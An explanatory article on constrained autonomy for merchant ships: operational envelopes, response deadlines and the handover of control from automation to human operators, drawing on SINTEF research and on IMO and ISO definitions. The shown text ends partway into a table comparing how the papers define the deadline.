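# Constrained autonomy in ships: operational envelopes, response deadlines and handover in worsening conditions

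## What constrained autonomy means on a ship

Constrained autonomy is a way of sharing control of a ship between automation and people. The automation controls the ship alone only in conditions where it can work out how long it can safely do so, and it must alert a human early enough for that person to take over. Ørnulf Jan Rødseth and colleagues at SINTEF Ocean, a marine research institute in Trondheim, Norway, developed the idea from 2017 on for merchant ships that would sail with a small crew or none. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, calls such vessels maritime autonomous surface ships (MASS). Its MASS Code, a non-mandatory safety code for cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more, has been in force since 1 July 2026 (U.S. Coast Guard, 2026).

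### The watch, the shore and the rules at sea

On a conventional merchant ship, one person at a time, the officer of the watch, is in charge of navigation. The officer stands on the bridge, typically for four hours, keeps a lookout by eye and radar, checks the ship's position against the planned route, and changes course or speed when another vessel comes too close. Most watches on an ocean crossing pass without incident, but the officer stays on the bridge because nobody can predict when an incident will occur.

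A remote operations centre moves some or all of this work ashore, where a control room receives the ship's position, sensor pictures and machinery data over a communication link. *Characterization of autonomy in merchant ships* (Rødseth, Nordahl and Hoem, 2018) describes two ways of running one. Under supervisory control, an operator monitors several ships and occasionally adjusts a speed or a track. Under remote control, the operator commands a ship directly because its automation cannot handle the situation alone. "Operator" here means whoever must take control when called, whether that person is ashore or asleep in a cabin on board.

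To judge whether another ship is a danger, officers rely on two numbers. The closest point of approach (CPA) is the smallest distance two ships will reach if both keep their course and speed, and the time to the closest point of approach (TCPA) is how long they will take to get there. If **r** is the other ship's position relative to one's own and **v** its relative velocity, then

TCPA = −(**r** · **v**) / |**v**|²  and  CPA = |**r** + **v** × TCPA|.

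Suppose a ship heads north at 12 knots (nautical miles per hour) and another heads south at the same speed, six miles ahead and half a mile off to one side. They close at 24 knots, so they will be nearest each other in fifteen minutes (the TCPA), at a distance of half a mile (the CPA). Both figures no longer hold once either ship turns.

COLREG, the international regulations for preventing collisions at sea, sets out what the officer must then do. When two power-driven ships cross, for example, the one with the other on its starboard (right-hand) side gives way, and the other normally holds its course and speed. The rules also require every vessel to keep a proper lookout. In *Using the operational envelope to make autonomous ships safer*, Fjørtoft and Rødseth (2020) pointed out that, for ships without a crew, COLREG was unclear about the role of the remote operations centre and the requirements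 for handing control from automation to an operator.

### Automatic and autonomous

Autopilots have steered ships for about a century. A simple autopilot holds a heading or follows a track regardless of what lies ahead. Engineers disagree about whether such a device counts as autonomous. The Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE), whose standard J3016 classifies automation in cars, prefers to avoid the word and use "driving automation".

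Ship researchers have kept the distinction between automatic and autonomous. ISO/TS 23860 (ISO, 2022), the International Organization for Standardization's vocabulary for autonomous ships, defines both terms, and *A Criticism of Proposed Levels of Autonomy for MASS* (Rødseth and Wennersberg, 2023) gives the definitions in slightly altered wording. A process or piece of equipment is *automatic* if it can function without human control under specified conditions. It is *autonomous* if it has been designed and verified to run under certain conditions with automation in control and no human assistance. *Towards approval of autonomous ship systems by their operational envelope* (Rødseth, Wennersberg and Nordahl, 2021) explains that the definition of automatic uses the word "can" to allow for equipment that runs by itself but still needs somebody's attention.

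Rødseth and Wennersberg apply the distinction to one autopilot in three settings:

- **Open water, no obstacles ahead.** The operator knows that no collision is possible for a sufficient time. The autopilot is autonomous with respect to safe sailing, since the operator can trust it for that time.
- **Water with obstacles, a human watching.** The autopilot steers exactly as before, but the operator must keep judging whether it is still safe to leave it engaged. It is now merely automatic.
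- **Water with obstacles, and an anti-collision radar connected.** The radar alerts the operator sufficiently long before a dangerous situation can arise. Until the alert sounds, the operator can trust the autopilot, and it is autonomous again.

The steering function is identical throughout, but the operator doesn't always have good grounds to stop watching. In open water, those grounds lie in the operator's own knowledge of the surroundings. The open-water example is therefore a poor model for the rest of the theory, which requires the machine to establish how long it can be left. The real prototype of constrained autonomy is the autopilot with the alerting radar. In an earlier paper, *Defining Ship Autonomy by Characteristic Factors*, Rødseth thought an autopilot in calm weather, open sea and little traffic could easily pass for "automatic" instead. The paper appeared in the 2018 Busan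 conference volume, Lee and Rødseth's *Proceedings of the 1st International Conference on Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*.

### The trouble with partial autonomy

Suppose a shipowner installs a more capable system that avoids other vessels by itself in most encounters, but its makers cannot list the encounters in which it will fail. Rødseth's Busan paper calls this partial autonomy. The system can keep the ship safe for some time, but neither it nor the operator can predict how long. Because the operator may have to step in at short notice, they must stay close to the controls and judge for themselves when it is safe to leave briefly. Rødseth concluded that partial autonomy generally allows no greater reduction in crew than plain automation does, and that designers should avoid it in most cases.

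It also gives people a job they do badly. Rødseth drew on work by the human-factors researcher David Kaber, who described how operators of highly automated systems grow complacent, settle for solutions that are just good enough, and lose track of the situation, so that they cannot find the right action when they suddenly have to step in. A watchkeeper who supervises a reliable system through a week of empty ocean seems likely to develop the same problems.

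Constrained autonomy is the proposed way out. The automation may be no cleverer than in the partial case. The difference is that its designers give it explicit limits, and set them so that the system can detect when it is about to exceed them and call the operator in time. Two quantities express "in time". The response deadline, T_DL, is the shortest time, in the present conditions, before the automation must start a fallback (a planned retreat, such as stopping and holding position) if no human takes over. The maximum response time, T_MR, is the longest time the operator needs to reach the controls, understand the situation and be ready to act. The operator may leave the controls only while

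T_DL > T_MR.

Rødseth and Wennersberg give the example of a crew that sleeps through the night on an ocean passage with nobody ashore as backup. If the crew needs twenty minutes to take over, the automation must be able to guarantee them at least that long. They think this may be feasible on the open sea in fair weather with a good long-range radar. In a busy strait, the same ship could not guarantee that much time, so someone would have to stand watch.

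The Busan paper also claims that constrained autonomy would make testing easier. Rare and strange traffic situations are too numerous for any test programme to cover, and if engineers have trained a collision-avoidance function by deep learning, they cannot state in advance where its abilities end. Limiting what the automation may attempt would leave the rarest cases to the human, so there would be fewer situations to test. Rødseth thought it reasonable to expect fewer human-factor problems as well, but he and his team had not studied the effect, and he did not yet know how easily designers could identify the right limits. He expected this to be fairly simple for object detection, where designers could specify the weather in which the sensors reliably identify objects of a given size and type. For collision avoidance he could only suggest possible limits, such as the number of nearby ships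 and their distance.

### An older practice, and the papers since 2017

Seafarers already know a similar arrangement from the engine room, which is unattended at night on many ships. Alarms call the duty engineer when a temperature, pressure or level leaves its permitted range. Rødseth lists the periodically unmanned engine room among the examples in his Busan paper, with the engineers as backup and the bridge monitoring. But he gives it his lowest degree of automation and reserves constrained autonomy for the periodically unmanned bridge. The two are therefore alike in staffing and alarms more than in his formal categories. In *Learning to Swim*, Ugé and Hochgeschurz also start from the contrast between engine rooms, which can run without a crew, and the bridge, which must have one. They describe B0 | BZERO, a project that aims to run the bridge without watchkeepers for eight hours. The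 bridge is harder to leave unattended because a navigator has to respond to whatever other ships do, while most engine trouble begins inside the ship, where its own sensors can detect it.

Uncrewed ships are older than the theory of constrained autonomy. *Constrained Autonomy for a Better Human–Automation Interface* (2021) mentions a 1982–1988 Japanese project on remote control of ships, and the floating rocket platform *Odyssey*, which operated without people aboard during launches between 1999 and 2014. The European Union's MUNIN project (2012–2015) was the first large study of uncrewed merchant ships. It concluded that such ships would normally need a continuously staffed control centre on shore to be cost-effective, and constrained autonomy is based on this premise.

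In October 2017, Rødseth and Håvard Nordahl published the first version of the classification in a set of definitions for the Norwegian Forum for Autonomous Ships, an industry and research network. When Rødseth, Nordahl and Hoem took it up in 2018, "constrained" meant that the ship's actions had programmable limits, such as how far it could deviate from its planned track or speed before it had to alert the crew. These limits were attractive partly because they made the ship predictable. A hostile party who staged a false collision threat could not drive it far off its route.

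Later that year, Rødseth's Busan paper introduced a time limit called "operator command latency", T_OCL, the longest the operator could take to respond before the ship went into a fallback. The ship might drift from a situation that the automation could handle into one that only a human could resolve. Rødseth required every such reachable situation to stay safe for longer than T_OCL with nobody acting. But T_OCL was set by the design, and nothing tied it to how long people take to respond. In 2020, Fjørtoft and Rødseth used the pair of values that has lasted, T_MR for the time the human needs and T_DL for the time the automation can give.

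The 2021 paper by Rødseth, Wennersberg and Nordahl made comparing the two a requirement for safe operation. It also distinguished partial from constrained autonomy more clearly. T_DL is greater than zero in both cases, but the automation can calculate it only in the constrained case. In 2023, Rødseth and Wennersberg gave the name "constrained autonomy domain" to the conditions in which the automation can both control the ship and reliably call a human in time. Over the same years, the group reversed its position on separating automation from autonomy. In 2018, Rødseth, Nordahl and Hoem had described them as regions on a continuum and advised against separating them too sharply, but by 2023 the group's whole argument depended on that separation.

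### Why ships are not large, slow cars

Much of the vocabulary came from the car industry, and the group started from the SAE standard. In *Cars and MASS*, a talk at the Hamburg shipping fair, Rødseth (2022) gave rough figures for the differences between cars and ships.

| | Car | Ship |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | €20,000 | €20,000,000 |
| Length of voyage | under 1 day | 1–45 days |
| Crew | 1 | about 10 |
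| Typical speed | 100 km/h | 30 km/h |
| Range at which it detects obstacles | 50 m | 6,000 m |
| Crew reaction time | 2 seconds | 12 minutes |
| Number in the world | 1.3 billion | 96,000 |

The reaction times in these rows appear to give the time available before the vehicle reaches a stationary object, not how fast anyone reacts. A car at 100 km/h covers 50 metres in 1.8 seconds, and a ship at 30 km/h covers 6,000 metres in twelve minutes. A second ship coming head-on at the same speed would cut the twelve minutes to six, and a large ship needs some of that time to turn. Even so, having minutes rather than seconds makes the scheme plausible at sea. According to the conference abstract of Rødseth and Wennersberg's 2023 paper, dangerous situations there develop slowly enough that automation may be able to warn an operator well before anyone has to act.

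Constrained autonomy also makes financial sense for ships. A €20 million ship that could do great damage can justify the cost of a share in a control centre, unlike a €20,000 car, where the backup, if there is one, is the person in the seat. Rødseth and Wennersberg doubt that merchant ships will ever do without human backup. Owners are unlikely to leave so valuable an asset unsupervised, and lawyers broadly agree that a ship must have a captain somewhere with some control over it. Once operators are on duty in a centre, leaving complicated situations to them will usually cost less than automating every one.

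### Does autonomy have levels?

Most writers on the subject grade autonomy on a scale, but their scales differ. Rødseth and Vagia (2020), in *A taxonomy for autonomy in industrial autonomous mobile robots*, found no common definition of autonomy for mobile robots, decades after the concept first appeared. Rødseth and Wennersberg propose dropping the grades. If autonomy means that the operator can trust the automation to do its job unattended, then at any moment the operator either can or cannot. On the best-known scale, the ten levels that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published in 1978, the human effectively remains in control through the sixth. On this view, those six levels are ways of operating a ship with computer help and should not be called levels of autonomy. Whether the operator is aboard or ashore, which IMO's scale takes into account, changes only T_MR and does not affect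 the definition.

The scales were made for different purposes. Human-factors researchers use theirs to study workload and awareness. IMO drew up four degrees to find out how its existing rules would apply to ships with more automation and fewer people aboard. DNV and Lloyd's Register, classification societies that certify ships against technical rules, attach requirements to each of their levels, and a military-derived framework called ALFUS is used to compare unmanned systems. All these tasks remain even if autonomy is a yes-or-no matter. A ship runs many processes at once, and Rødseth and Wennersberg themselves note that fire protection might need to be autonomous for a whole voyage while navigation is autonomous only in favourable conditions. Anyone choosing between two designs will want to know which is autonomous in more functions and conditions. Rødseth and Wennersberg reply that functions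 and conditions do vary, but not along a single numbered scale.

*A responsibility-centered approach to defining levels of automation* (2019) had already suggested a similar idea, defining autonomy by who bears responsibility instead of by what the machine can do. The Norwegian group still uses gradations, however. Its 2021 paper has four degrees of automation and four of human control, and Rødseth and colleagues (2022), in *Levels of autonomy for ships*, turned these into a set of "more practically useful levels" based on how owners would probably organise their crews. Even the 2023 paper sorts operation into three modes: the operator in exclusive control, the operator assisted by automation, and constrained autonomy. Rødseth and Wennersberg concede that a reader might find nothing fundamentally new in this. They defend it because, when they assessed the risks of such ships, they found that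 it stated more clearly what automation and operators each have to do, but they do not test it against the scales it would replace. The yes-or-no version is clearly useful to the person on duty, though, because an officer cannot tell from a level number whether it is safe to leave the bridge.

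## How the operational envelope is defined

An officer who wants to leave the bridge needs to know in which conditions the automation can manage alone, and who is in control in all the others. Designers record both in the operational envelope, which covers every condition in which the automation and people that make up the ship system should together be able to operate. SAE's operational design domain, a narrower concept from the car industry, covers the conditions in which a particular automated function should work, but not what the driver has to do. In 2021 Rødseth and colleagues extended this concept to include people, because they expected most autonomous ships to share control between automation and human operators.

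### States, functions and responsibilities

Designers begin with a *state space*, the set of all combinations of values that their chosen variables can take. Some variables describe the ship's surroundings, such as visibility, wind, wave height, traffic density and the depth of water under the keel. Others describe the ship itself, such as which sensors are working, the condition of the engine, the ship's stability and the communication link to shore. Each state is one combination of values, for example five miles' visibility, a light wind, two ships nearby and one radar out of order. A few variables only determine whether an operation is allowed. If a ship may sail only in daylight, the state space includes the time of day even though no controller uses it to steer.

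The internal variables, which describe the ship's own condition, are easy to forget. Rødseth and colleagues compared six guidelines for approving autonomous ships, one from the Norwegian Maritime Authority and five from classification societies. Several did not explicitly require designers to document how the ship's condition affects each function. Rødseth and colleagues argued that approval must cover these effects, since a ship that has lost a sensor may no longer be able to do what it could before.

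The next step is to decide who does what in each state. For every function, such as navigation, energy production or cargo handling, designers divide the state space into regions and assign the function in each region to automation, to a human or to both. Rødseth and colleagues call the result the *function mapping*. If O is the state space and M_jk is region k for function j, the mapping has to meet two requirements:

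M_j1 ∪ M_j2 ∪ … = O, for every function j

M_jk ∩ M_jl = ∅, whenever k ≠ l

Under the first, every state has a valid assignment for every function. Under the second, no state has two assignments for the same function.

Suppose the designer of a coastal ship gives navigation to the automation in waves of up to two metres, and to the operator in dense traffic. These instructions put both in charge in calm water with dense traffic, and neither in charge in three-metre waves with no other ship in sight. The designer can fix this by giving navigation to the automation only when waves are low and traffic is light, and to the operator in all other conditions.

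The second requirement above follows Rødseth and colleagues' explanation in words. Their printed formula is weaker because it requires only that no state lies in all of a function's regions at once, so two regions out of three could still overlap. Taken literally, the formula would also forbid a function from having a single region that covers everything, but their own worked example includes one.

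An earlier version of the scheme, published by Fjørtoft and Rødseth in 2020, included events as well as states. It built the operational envelope from pairs (s, e), where s is a state and e is an event that can occur in it, including technical failures that the designers anticipate. Pairing them helps because the same event can call for different responses in different states. A radar failure may leave the ship plenty of time in open water but require a human at once in a narrow channel. Fjørtoft and Rødseth also allowed the envelope to vary over a voyage, since many pairs matter only in certain phases, such as leaving the berth or sailing along the coast.

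### From Orkanger to Trondheim

A state space with a dozen variables has too many states to consider one by one. Rødseth and colleagues used a ship sailing between Orkanger and Trondheim, two ports on the same Norwegian fjord, to show how to reduce the work. They divided the outward voyage into ten legs and port operations, and the return voyage into another ten.

Many of these twenty operations resemble one another, so they grouped them into six *use cases*. The term comes from the Unified Modeling Language (UML), a standard set of diagrams for describing systems. A use case such as "sheltered transit" applies to any leg whose conditions fall within its stated ranges, wherever that leg happens to be. The ranges concern variables such as the water under the keel, traffic density, speed, cargo volume and, during loading, the ship's stability. Fixed limits can apply as well, for instance a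 maximum wave height of two metres. Each use case occupies its own part of the state space, and together the six make up the whole:

O = U_1 ∪ U_2 ∪ … ∪ U_6

Rødseth and colleagues then mapped three functions onto this space and needed only eight regions. Energy production has one region, which covers all six use cases. Cargo handling has three and can be inactive. Navigation has the remaining four, which do not match the use cases exactly. The operator navigates both in port and in dense traffic, so one region covers both situations. This splits the sheltered-transit use case, because on the same stretch of fjord the automation navigates in normal traffic and the operator in dense traffic. The operator also controls berthing and unberthing, which share a separate region and also involve the mooring and charging systems.

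Assigning three functions separately in each of twenty operations would have taken sixty decisions, compared with eight here. A new route also needs no new assignments if its conditions fit within the existing use cases, which could simplify its approval. A real ship has more than three functions, however. Merging one leg with others also loses whatever made that leg difficult, such as a ferry crossing or a strong cross-current, unless the designers make sure that some variable captures it.

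### Three domains, one inside another

In 2023 Rødseth and Wennersberg described the operational envelope in simpler terms, as the largest of three nested domains. Inside it lies the operational design domain, where the automation can control the ship. Inside that lies the constrained autonomy domain, where it can also reliably call the operator in time. The fallback states are outside all three. The control mode depends on how far in the ship is:

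| Where the ship is | Control mode | Who is in control | Time available and time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the constrained autonomy domain | Constrained autonomous | The automation; the operator may do other things | T_DL > T_MR |
| In the operational design domain, but outside the constrained autonomy domain | Operator assisted | The operator, who may leave the controls briefly at their own judgement | T_DL unknown to the automation; T_MR = 0 |
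| In the operational envelope, but outside the operational design domain | Operator exclusive | The operator, who must be able to act immediately | T_DL = 0; T_MR = 0 |

The innermost domain has to be smaller than the operational design domain because people take time to respond. SAE's concept implies that a human must attend as soon as the automation leaves its design conditions. Suppose a ship's automation can navigate safely in visibility down to two miles, and fog could reduce visibility by a mile in ten minutes. If the operator needs ten minutes to take over, the automation must alert them at three miles, so the constrained autonomy domain ends there.

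The constrained autonomy domain therefore also changes size when the operator moves, even if the ship and the weather stay the same. If the operator goes from a chair on the bridge to a bunk below, T_MR rises and the domain shrinks, but the operational design domain does not change.

In the middle row of the table, T_MR is zero even though the operator may leave for short periods. An operator who is away cannot respond instantly, so the zero makes sense only as a duty to remain available, because the automation cannot guarantee any particular amount of warning. This part of the operational design domain includes what Fjørtoft and Rødseth had treated in 2020 as an undetermined region, containing situations that the automation may or may not be able to solve. They associated this region particularly with artificial intelligence, and wanted designers to remove it by either setting a time limit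 for each such situation or giving it to the operator. The 2023 scheme keeps the region and puts the operator in charge of it.

When the ship crosses from one domain to another inside the operational envelope, control passes between the automation and the operator as the designers planned. Rødseth and Wennersberg do not count this as a fallback, which begins only when the ship cannot stay inside the envelope. Even with human help, the ship can operate only within the envelope. Most autonomous ship projects that Rødseth and Wennersberg knew of, including the Norwegian container ship *Yara Birkeland*, could operate only in a defined and relatively sheltered area of national waters.

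### Boundaries a ship can measure

These domains are useful at sea only if the ship can detect which one it is in, so its designers have to express each boundary in quantities that instruments can measure or calculate.

Fjørtoft and Rødseth gave a small example called "following track", in which a ship sails along a planned route between two points. Its situation is always in one of three states, S1, S2 or S3, depending on visibility, CPA and TCPA. A camera can help to estimate visibility. Radar or lidar, which measures distance with laser light, can supply CPA and TCPA. The automatic identification system (AIS), through which ships broadcast their identity and position by radio, is another source, and sensors along the fairway could also contribute.

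The ship begins in S1. If it detects a possible collision and the predicted CPA is below one nautical mile, it moves to S2 and activates a smaller collision-avoidance envelope within the larger one. If the conflict becomes more serious, it moves to S3, and once the danger has passed it returns to S1. If it has to leave the larger envelope, it enters the fallback state F1, a full stop. Fjørtoft and Rødseth expected T_DL to be shorter in S3 than in S1, because less time remains for anyone to gain control.

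The two ships described earlier, approaching head-on from six miles apart and half a mile off each other's line, would meet the test for S2 fifteen minutes before their closest approach. This early warning is the advantage of using CPA, but CPA is only a forecast. If a ship that was going to pass three miles away turns towards one's own ship, the CPA can drop below a mile within a few minutes. The automation can therefore detect that it has crossed a measurable boundary, but may not be able to predict this in advance.

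### The limits chosen for B ZERO

The most detailed list of such boundaries comes from B ZERO, the project for an eight-hour watch-free bridge. Ugé and Hochgeschurz started from a literature search and sent a questionnaire to six project partners with nautical or technical experience. The four with nautical experience had spent an average of 14 years at sea, and two still worked as navigators. After two online workshops with all the partners, the project had a preliminary operational design domain with 15 factors. When any factor reaches its limit, the system calls an officer to the bridge. Depending on the factor, the officer must take over immediately or may assess the situation and leave the system in control.

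| Factor | Limit | What the officer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Roll angle | 10° or more | Assess |
| Pitch angle | 25° or more | Assess |
| Roll period; pitch period; speed; distance off the planned track | Not yet set | Assess |
| Water under the keel | 50 m or less | Take over |
| Water under the keel, compared with the estimate | 0.7 times the estimate or less | Assess |
| Time until a part of the voyage marked unsuitable for autonomy | 12 minutes or less | Take over |
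| Gap between estimated and scheduled arrival at the next waypoint | 15 minutes or more | Take over |
| Traffic density | "Heavy", not yet defined | Take over |
| CPA and TCPA, when the other ship must give way | 1.5 nautical miles and 15 minutes, or less | Assess |
| CPA and TCPA, when own ship must give way | 1.5 nautical miles and 12 minutes, or less | Assess |
| Loss of a radar target | Within 12 nautical miles, with no AIS data | Assess |
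| Wind | Beaufort 8 (a gale) or more | Take over |
| Visibility | 3 nautical miles or less | Assess |
| Equipment | Failure of any of 12 named systems, including radar, GPS and steering gear | Take over |

Some conditions are hard for a machine to measure, so the officers assess them while planning the voyage and mark each part of the route as suitable or unsuitable for autonomy. Shallow water, areas under vessel traffic control, dangerous areas and places where they expect bad weather are unsuitable. The master and selected crew may also adjust the numerical limits, because a roll that is harmless on one ship may be dangerous on another.

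Five of the 15 factors still had no value when Ugé and Hochgeschurz published the list in 2021, and they did not yet know how the system would measure visibility. They also acknowledged that the limits reflected human abilities more than the system's, and that people could make mistakes when classifying the route. The paper is also inconsistent in places. The list leaves out wave height, presumably using roll and pitch instead, but a later example gives B ZERO a wave limit of six metres and no restriction on visibility.

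The list has two further problems. Apart from CPA and TCPA, most factors have their own limits regardless of the others. A ship that is rolling nine degrees in a Beaufort 7 wind, with visibility just over three miles, is within every limit, though a careful officer might already want to be on the bridge. The limits also differ in how much warning they give. An officer gets up to 12 minutes before the ship reaches an unsuitable part of the route. At Beaufort 8, the officer must take over at once but may still be on the way to the bridge. A constrained autonomy domain would need a second, earlier limit for wind and visibility. No earlier limit is possible for a sudden equipment failure, so the ship would need enough working equipment to continue safely until someone arrives.

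### Competing definitions

IMO agreed in June 2023 to use "operational envelope" as a working term, according to the International Association of Classification Societies (IACS, 2026). Organisations still use the term with slightly different meanings.

The definition in ISO's *Ships and marine technology* (ISO/TS 23860, 2022) is closest to the Norwegian group's. It defines the operational envelope as the conditions "and related operator control modes" for which designers intend the ship system, including all *tolerable events*. A tolerable event is one with a planned response that keeps the ship within its operational envelope. The two definitions are circular unless designers list the events. The control modes describe how closely the operator is involved, from monitoring, through strategic control (instructions for a whole fleet) and tactical control (for example, changing the minimum CPA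 and letting the ship plan its own manoeuvre), to direct control. ISO avoided the term "operational design domain" because the operational envelope includes operation by humans and relates differently to fallbacks. ISO is now reviewing the vocabulary.

IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* defines the operational envelope only as "the description of the MASS's operational capabilities and limitations". This wording comes almost unchanged from IACS's *Definitions of terminology of MASS and autonomous systems* (2024), a submission to IMO. The only reason IACS gave for the change was that it simplified the definition. IACS also proposed deleting strategic and tactical control, because the draft Code did not use the terms. IMO's definition does not mention people, but its list of what the envelope must contain includes the allocation of tasks between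 people and systems, so IMO and ISO differ on this point more in wording than in substance.

ISO and IMO differ in substance over geography. ISO asks for geographic or fairway conditions, such as the type of water, while IMO requires the geographic area of operations. Rødseth and colleagues devised their version largely to avoid requiring a specific area, so that owners could move a ship to similar waters without starting again. But IMO has followed the more common practice. Five of the six guidelines that Rødseth and colleagues reviewed required a specific area, and the American Bureau of Shipping listed it as part of the operational envelope itself.

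The term "operational design domain" causes more confusion. Rødseth and Wennersberg use it for automated control, while IMO gives one to each system or function, including those that people operate remotely, and requires it to cover component failures. If a system leaves its operational design domain while the ship stays within its operational envelope, IMO calls this a *degraded state*. In the Norwegian scheme, the same event may be routine. For example, a ship may enter a busy strait where its automation cannot navigate, and the operator takes over as planned, although nothing has failed or degraded. IMO also allows planned changes of mode, so whether the ship counts as degraded depends largely on whether the operator takes over before the ship reaches the boundary. IMO's Code is not fully consistent about degraded states, since another clause describes continued operation at reduced performance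 as a fallback state.

In 2025 research with the University of Warwick, Lloyd's Register applied the operational design domain to the whole ship, defining it as the environmental, geographical and operational conditions in which the ship can operate safely. The operational envelope "extends" this domain by adding system configurations, changes of state and the division of tasks between humans and automation. For Rødseth and Wennersberg, the envelope also covers a wider set of conditions than the domain, since it includes those in which only a human can control the ship. Lloyd's Register undertook the work partly to resolve such ambiguities. ClassNK, the Japanese classification society, had earlier added to them by using "operational design domain" for something close to the Norwegian operational envelope.

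ISO and IMO both have terms for what the automation can do and for what the whole ship can do, but neither has a term for the constrained autonomy domain, the smaller set of conditions in which an operator can safely be away from the controls.

### Can the list be complete?

The main objection to the method is that nobody can show that the designers have thought of everything. The two requirements on the function mapping guarantee an assignment for every state in the state space, but the state space contains only the variables that somebody chose to include. Rødseth and colleagues called a complete set of use cases and functions critical for approval, but admitted that how to ensure completeness was "still being researched". They argued that a standard, structured method would help significantly, and pointed to UML diagrams and to templates of ship processes and voyage phases from AUTOSHIP,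 a European research project.

This reply answers part of the objection. A template can remind designers of a voyage phase or function they have left out. If they divide each variable into bands, software can also find combinations without an assignment. Neither method will reveal a variable that nobody considered. *Foundation models on the bridge*, by Christensen, Tufte and colleagues (2025), gives the example of a diver-down flag, which warns of people in the water. Visibility, wind, depth and traffic may all be within their limits. The ship's measurements then still place it in its constrained autonomy domain, so the automation does not call anyone, and any T_DL it has calculated does not account for the divers.

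The list is even harder to write for automation that learns from examples because, as Christensen and colleagues note, its limits are implicit in its training data. Other ships are a problem too. Rødseth and colleagues thought designers could model obstacles, weather and visibility, but that it was generally impossible to know what the person steering another ship would do in a complex situation.

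IMO requires the operational envelope to cover "reasonably foreseeable" degraded states, not every possible one, and sets the general standard at the safety expected of a conventional ship. Officers don't have a complete list of dangers either, but an officer who sees an unfamiliar flag can slow down and find out what it means, whereas automation that checks only the listed variables will carry on. Fallback states do not solve this problem, because the ship enters one only after something has detected that it can no longer stay in its operational envelope. IMO calls it an *unsafe state* when a ship is outside its operational envelope and has not reached a fallback state.

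One possible remedy is for the automation to detect anything unfamiliar as well as check its list. Christensen and colleagues propose a fast monitor that compares camera images with previous experience and raises an alert when a scene looks unusual. A slower vision-language model then interprets the scene and chooses a cautious manoeuvre. They tested the slower model on 40 harbour scenes and ran the full sequence on the water. The monitor would have to detect the flag, however, and the evidence that it works at sea comes from a small experiment.

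## How the automation calculates its response deadline

For dangers the designers foresaw, the automation has to convert its measurements into a response deadline, T_DL, in minutes. In the simplest case, this takes one division and one subtraction.

### Two ships meeting head-on

The figures in this example are illustrative. A cargo ship crosses the open sea at 12 knots in good weather. Its automation follows the planned track and monitors the radar, but leaves any avoiding action to an operator. Another ship approaches from dead ahead, also at 12 knots, so the two close at 24 knots, or 0.4 nautical miles a minute. The radar reliably detects ships at six miles, which is 15 minutes before these two would meet. Avoiding action must start at least four minutes before they meet, so the guaranteed time is 15 − 4 = 11 minutes. In general,

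T_DL = R / v − t_A

where R is the detection range, v the closing speed and t_A the time before the meeting at which avoiding action must start.

The same 11 minutes apply when the radar screen is empty, because a ship may be just beyond the six-mile range. After each sweep without a contact, the operator is again guaranteed 11 minutes. Once a ship appears, that time starts to run out, so the operator gets all of it only if the automation raises the alert on detection. Waiting five minutes to see whether the other ship turns away would prevent some needless calls, but would leave the operator only six minutes to respond.

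An operator who needs ten minutes to take over may therefore leave the bridge. A sleeping crew that needs 20 minutes may not. To let them sleep, the ship would have to detect others at a range of more than

v × (T_MR + t_A) = 0.4 × (20 + 4) = 9.6 miles.

This puts a number on the "good long-range radar" that Rødseth and Wennersberg thought a sleeping crew would require.

Fjørtoft and Rødseth noted that the automation could also calculate T_DL from sensors along the fairway. If a shore radar extended the range to ten miles, the guaranteed time would rise to 21 minutes, just enough for the sleeping crew. If the link to shore then failed, the crew would still have 21 minutes from the last radar picture, because it would have shown no ship within ten miles. The automation would have to wake them at once, since spending two minutes trying to restore the link first would leave them too little time.

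### Adding up the paths

Collision is only one of the things that can go wrong on a voyage, and trouble often develops in stages. Fjørtoft and Rødseth proposed a more general method, which treats the operation as a set of states with possible changes between them, like S1, S2 and S3 in their track-following example. It has four steps:

1. From the present state, list every sequence of changes that could end in a fallback state if no human acts. Each sequence is a path.
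2. For each state along a path, find the shortest time the ship could spend in it.
3. Add up these times for each path.
4. Take the smallest total, which is T_DL.

If P is the set of paths from the present state, and t_i is the shortest time in state i, then

T_DL = min over all p in P of ( Σ t_i, for every state i on path p ).

A typical path leads from a state the automation can handle to one only the operator can handle, and then to a fallback if the operator does not respond. Fjørtoft and Rødseth expected most paths to have two or three steps. They thought software might derive the deadline from a formal description of the ship's control tasks, but gave no procedure for finding the shortest time in each state.

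Suppose a ship is following its track along a coast with no traffic nearby, and its designers have found two paths to a fallback. The times, again invented, are in minutes.

| What goes wrong | Before it happens | While the automation can still cope | While only the operator can resolve it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another ship approaches | 0 | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| The ship loses its satellite position | 0 | 2 | 7 | 9 |

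The shorter path sets the deadline, so T_DL is nine minutes. The time before each event is counted as zero because either event could happen at any moment, so all the guaranteed time comes from the states that follow. If a single failure leads straight to a fallback, T_DL is zero and the operator can never leave. The designers then have to add something, such as a second position sensor, that lets the ship stay in a safe state for a while after the failure.

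### The shortest deadline on board

Navigation, power production, fire detection and the ship's other functions each have a deadline of their own. Rødseth and colleagues defined the deadline of the whole ship as the shortest of them:

T_DL = min over j of FDL(M_j, c)

Here c is the ship's current state, M_j is the function mapping for function j, and FDL is the method used to calculate the deadline for one function. The 2021 paper does not specify this method, but the sum over paths from 2020 would be one option.

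Suppose the ship in the head-on example has a clear sea ahead, and navigation alone would allow 11 minutes for a response. The engine's cooling water then starts to heat up, and the engine could shut down in six minutes. T_DL drops to six minutes, even though the sea ahead is still clear. An operator who needs ten minutes to return to the controls should already be there.

Unused functions have to count as having an unlimited deadline. Otherwise the automation could call the crew in mid-ocean because of an idle cargo crane. A function that the operator performs has a deadline of zero, so the whole ship's deadline is zero too. On the voyage from Orkanger to Trondheim, for example, the automation produces power throughout, but T_DL is zero in dense traffic because the operator is navigating.

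Different problems may also need different people, which a single minimum for the ship doesn't account for. Fjørtoft and Rødseth listed the kind of expertise an operator needs, such as navigation or engines, among the open issues of handover. In the example above, the minimum is six minutes, so an officer who could reach the bridge in five would satisfy the test. But if only the engineer can save the engine, and the engineer needs eight minutes, the engineer will arrive too late. A safer test compares each function's deadline with the response time of the person who would have to deal with it.

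The minimum can also mislead if designers calculate each function's deadline separately. The overheating engine might not shut down for 20 minutes, but the automation might reduce its power after five to protect it. The ship would then manoeuvre more slowly, and the four minutes allowed for avoiding action might no longer be enough. To include this effect, the designers need a path on which the engine loses power and another ship then appears.

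### When the clock starts and stops

The papers define the deadline in four different ways. Rødseth's 2018 paper in Lee and Rødseth's Busan volume uses the operator command latency, T_OCL, and the later papers all use T_DL.

| Year | The clock starts when | The clock stops when |
|---|---|---|
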